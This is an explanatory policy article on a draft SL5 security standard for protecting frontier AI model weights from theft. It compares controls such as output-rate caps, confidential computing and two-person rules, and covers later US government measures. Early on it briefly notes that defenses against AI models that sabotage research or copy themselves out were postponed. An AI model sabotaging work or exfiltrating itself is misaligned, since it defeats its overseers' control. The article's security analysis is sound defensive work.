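Six people wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that has brought together about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data-center operators. They thank OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, but say this doesn't imply endorsement. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

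The first version of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) concentrates on facilities, hardware and workforce, because companies must plan these years ahead. For example, a company can't add a security feature to a chip after it is made. The web edition, dated March and updated on June 4, has 43 controls in ten families.

The draft postpones most of the ordinary controls a secure facility needs. A complete version will build on Impact Level 6, a Defense Department baseline that incorporates FedRAMP High. FedRAMP High, the diffusion rule's main baseline, would be only the bottom layer. Thiergart and colleagues also postponed setting exact limits on outgoing data and specific defenses against AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out.

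### Ten controls compared

Under the standard, all work with the weights and research secrets takes place on a network with no outside connections, in rooms that follow much of the intelligence agencies' specification for SCIFs. Inside that network, "weight enclaves" contain the machines that work directly with the weights. Each enclave must fit within one facility.

| Control | What the SL5 Standard adds | Nearest requirement in Supplement 10 | Attack the difference would block |
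|---|---|---|---|
| PE-3(8), entry vestibules | Two interlocking doors and sensors at every entrance | Guards at entrances the company chooses | Following an employee through a door |
| PE-19(1), emanations | Radio shielding and filtered power | None | Reading signals that leak from equipment |
| PE-2(3), unescorted access | Top-level vetting, and always two people | Unescorted access after list checks | One recruited technician working alone |
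| SR-9, tamper protection | Protection for every part of an AI chip that handles unencrypted data | Unspecified mechanisms against tampering | Opening a running chip to read the weights |
| SC-49, hardware separation | AI chips that block the server from reading their memory | None | Copying weights from a hijacked server's memory |
| SC-7, network boundary | No connection to outside networks | Narrow, secured interfaces | Hacking in over the internet |
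| SC-7(10), exfiltration | Physical cap on data leaving an enclave | Limit for each interface, at a rate the company chooses | Raising a software limit and copying the weights out |
| CM-7(5), approved software | Only tested and signed code near the weights | List of approved programs | Running a malicious script from a researcher's account |
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Two people to approve sensitive operations on weights or keys | None | Misusing one administrator's stolen account |
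| PS-3, staff screening | Long disclosure form, interviews for top levels, new checks every 13 to 18 months | List checks and a vetting plan the company writes | Placing an agent with a false history, or recruiting someone who falls into debt |

Five of these controls (SR-9, SC-7, SC-7(10), CM-7(5) and PS-3) were already in FedRAMP High, and therefore in paragraph 14, but the SL5 Standard's versions are stricter. For example, under the ordinary CM-7(5), a company can put a researcher's coding tool on its list of approved programs, while the SL5 Standard prohibits interactive coding on any machine in a weight enclave.

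### The three most important differences

The physical cap on outgoing data matters most against remote hackers, because it works even if nobody notices the theft. RAND had proposed a similar limit at SL4. Thiergart and colleagues let each company set the cap according to the size of its model and how long it wants to delay thieves. If thieves can compress a trillion-parameter model to 125 gigabytes and the company wants to delay them for two years, the cap is about 2 kilobytes a second, or 500 tokens a second at four bytes each.

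That is very little for a company whose AI models do much of its research, but the standard suggests ways to work within the limit. Programs that need a lot of data can run inside the enclave and send out only their results. The company can also remove the model's reasoning before a reply leaves the enclave. If, hypothetically, nine of every ten tokens are reasoning, the model can produce 5,000 tokens a second under the same cap. The method fails if the outputs that must leave are nearly as large as the weights, and Thiergart and colleagues conceded that a company would then need other controls.

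The second difference is that SC-49 calls for a strict form of confidential computing, in which the AI chip, rather than the server, controls what the server can read. The chip encrypts anything confidential before it passes through the server. Chips also encrypt what they send one another, so an attacker who taps the cables between them gets only encrypted data.

No chip on the market fully met these requirements when the draft appeared. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depended on a protected area in the server's main processor, and commercial chips were generally still not designed to withstand physical attacks. Existing chips also had no defense against "composition attacks", in which an intruder runs approved operations in an order that copies data out. Chip companies have to build in most of these features before they finish a design, so BIS could not have required them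 by January 2026.

The two-person rule is the most useful addition against insiders. Under the SL5 Standard, only staff with the highest of five vetting levels may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present. If a hall needs staff around the clock, the rule requires at least nine people working 40-hour weeks (2 × 168 ÷ 40 = 8.4).

Suppose a spy service has an independent 10 percent chance of recruiting each of the nine. It would recruit at least one about 61 percent of the time, but at least two only about 23 percent of the time, and two of the recruits would still have to share a shift. The company can lower the risk further by changing the pairs without warning.

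The draft is more lenient about who approves the building. A government official inspects and approves a SCIF, but the draft lets the company's own chief security officer or site manager give the approval. Thiergart and colleagues listed the value of such self-certification as an open question. They were also unsure whether a private employer can ever vet staff well enough to stop an OC5 operation without government help.

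### A national sprint

Nevo, who led the RAND study of weight security, had already asked the government for that help in 2025. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argued that companies would not invest enough on their own, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and fall behind their rivals if they alone slow down for security. Under the proposal, the White House would coordinate the military, the intelligence agencies and several civilian departments for two to three years. The main steps outside the data centers themselves were:

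- The NSA and CISA would help AI companies audit their code, while the military research agency DARPA developed ways to replace insecure parts and prove mathematically that programs behave as intended.
- The government would share some of its own technology against tampering and emanations, pay for research on safer AI chips, and map the supply chains for hardware and software.
- CISA and the Pentagon's security-clearance agency would design screening for AI staff, possibly with changes to employment law. Nuclear regulation offers a precedent.
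- The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, break-ins and deception, and serious weaknesses would have to be fixed quickly.

Nevo proposed starting with a feasibility study of new and existing data-center sites. The Defense or Energy Department would then build small pilots that could run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, a pilot could also house a model that was found after training to need SL5. The government would own and run the later full-scale sites with private partners, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

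Nevo estimated that the full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is a lot for a security program but modest next to the $1 trillion in pledged AI investment that the Cato Institute cited in its comment on the diffusion rule, of which $50 billion would be 5 percent. But Nevo's estimate covers whole data centers, so it doesn't show how much more a company would pay to secure a site it already planned to build.

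The quarterly attacks may be the most worthwhile part of the plan, because an attack by the NSA would show whether a company's security team could detect a state hacker. But agencies might hold back their best zero-days, since using them would risk revealing them.

### The price in speed

An SL5 facility would slow some research. A scientist who wants to examine a model's internals would have to write the code outside the enclave, have it tested and signed, and then send it in. Experiments that don't use the weights could run in the wider network with fewer checks, which would limit the slowdown.

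Training one model across several sites would be much harder, because enclaves at different sites would not be allowed to connect directly over a network. Transfers above the cap would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggested that some kinds of training might work with one delivery a day, but called the idea speculative. They did not know whether long-distance links could ever be safe enough against a state, even if the data passed through two encryption devices from different suppliers.

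The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods that work in office networks may not be feasible at the data rates of AI systems, and that isolating machines after an intrusion wastes expensive computing time. For example, if each chip earns $2 an hour, a company that shuts down 100,000 chips for three days loses $14.4 million (the inputs are invented). Managers will therefore be tempted to let a suspicious cluster run while they investigate, and a written rule on who may shut it down would help.

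The largest sacrifice under the standard is that a company can't offer a model to the public over the internet while keeping it in the protected network. The network has no publicly accessible parts because the standard is mainly meant for a company close to automating AI research, whose models are worth more for internal work than for sale. A company could keep its newest model at SL5 and protect the models it sells less strictly, but each model would then lose SL5 protection when it was released.

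It is also doubtful that SL5 will be ready in time. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, when the Task Force's target window begins, and any delay in chip design would push SL5 past that date. There has been some practical progress. According to MATS, a research training program, the SL5 team has been prototyping mock data centers with leading AI companies. These can show which procedures are too burdensome, but SL5 also needs chips that don't exist yet.

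### Could such a site stand on foreign soil?

The standard allows a network to span several places if each meets all the requirements, and the US government maintains SCIFs abroad. But those in embassies have diplomatic protection and their own security officers, which a commercial data center in Abu Dhabi would lack. Thiergart and colleagues also had no settled way to screen non-US citizens and staff at international offices. They doubted that privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow all the monitoring they wanted, so other countries' laws could be a serious obstacle.

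The controls most useful against a host state are built into the chips. Before headquarters sends the weights, it can require cryptographic proof that each chip is genuine and runs approved firmware. If soldiers seize the building, chips that detect tampering can erase their keys. These controls would protect a foreign site far better than guards could. But a host that kept the chips could study them in its own laboratories for years, and nobody has shown that a commercial AI chip can withstand that.

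The simpler answer is to keep frontier weights at home and serve foreign customers remotely, so that the host state has no building to raid and no technicians to threaten. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) left this route open, and its paragraph 7 ruled out closing it unless the same restriction applied to computers in the United States.

It adds little delay for most uses. Light in optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a signal needs about 0.11 seconds to cover the roughly 22,000 kilometers from Virginia to Abu Dhabi and back. Real cables take longer routes, but a customer who waits several seconds for an answer will hardly notice. The delay matters more for live conversation or for controlling machines.

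Foreign governments may object that their citizens' data has to leave the country and that the American government can cut off the service. The second objection has been stronger since June 2026, when Anthropic shut off two models for everyone after an American order. Keeping a copy of the model locally would not do much to prevent a cutoff, because its American owner could switch that copy off too. For data that must stay in the country, a company could store a weaker model there and keep its strongest one in the United States.

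On balance, serving foreign customers remotely is the better choice for a company's strongest models, at least until chips can protect weights from whoever controls the data center. Remote service doesn't make the copy of the weights kept at home safe, because a server that answers customers abroad needs an outside connection and so falls short of SL5 wherever it is located.

### Have later US measures been stricter?

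The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, took up several of Nevo's ideas. It gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. The help may include threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, staff vetting, and research that companies can't do alone. The memorandum also called for a plan to build high-security AI computing facilities for the government's own national security work.

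The memorandum requires baseline AI security practices only for the "national security enterprise", meaning the military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It sets no rules for how private companies store their weights, though agencies could pass such requirements on to suppliers through contracts. A company with no such contract could decline the partnership and keep its weights as before.

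NIST has been writing its own overlays for AI, but it does not require anyone to use them. Its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) covers predictive AI, not frontier models, and assumes that an organization has already put in place the moderate baseline, one level below the diffusion rule's. Vincent reported in October, in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026), that a bipartisan Senate bill would direct the defense secretary to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, but that the guidance it calls for would be voluntary.

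From January 1, 2027, a new Illinois law will require large frontier developers to adopt safeguards that protect model weights from theft, tampering and unauthorized access, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. That duty doesn't depend on an export, so it can cover domestic copies, which the diffusion rule did not. But the duty is general and much less specific than paragraph 15, which calls for dedicated machines and monitored output rates.

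None of these measures sets a stricter public standard for stored weights than the three paragraphs BIS repealed. Eleven days after the repeal, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argued that the U.S. government must treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

Stricter requirements may exist in secret. NSPM-11 ordered a classified annex within 90 days. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration also had a separate framework for AI models that it had not released by mid-October, so outsiders could not even tell which models it covered.
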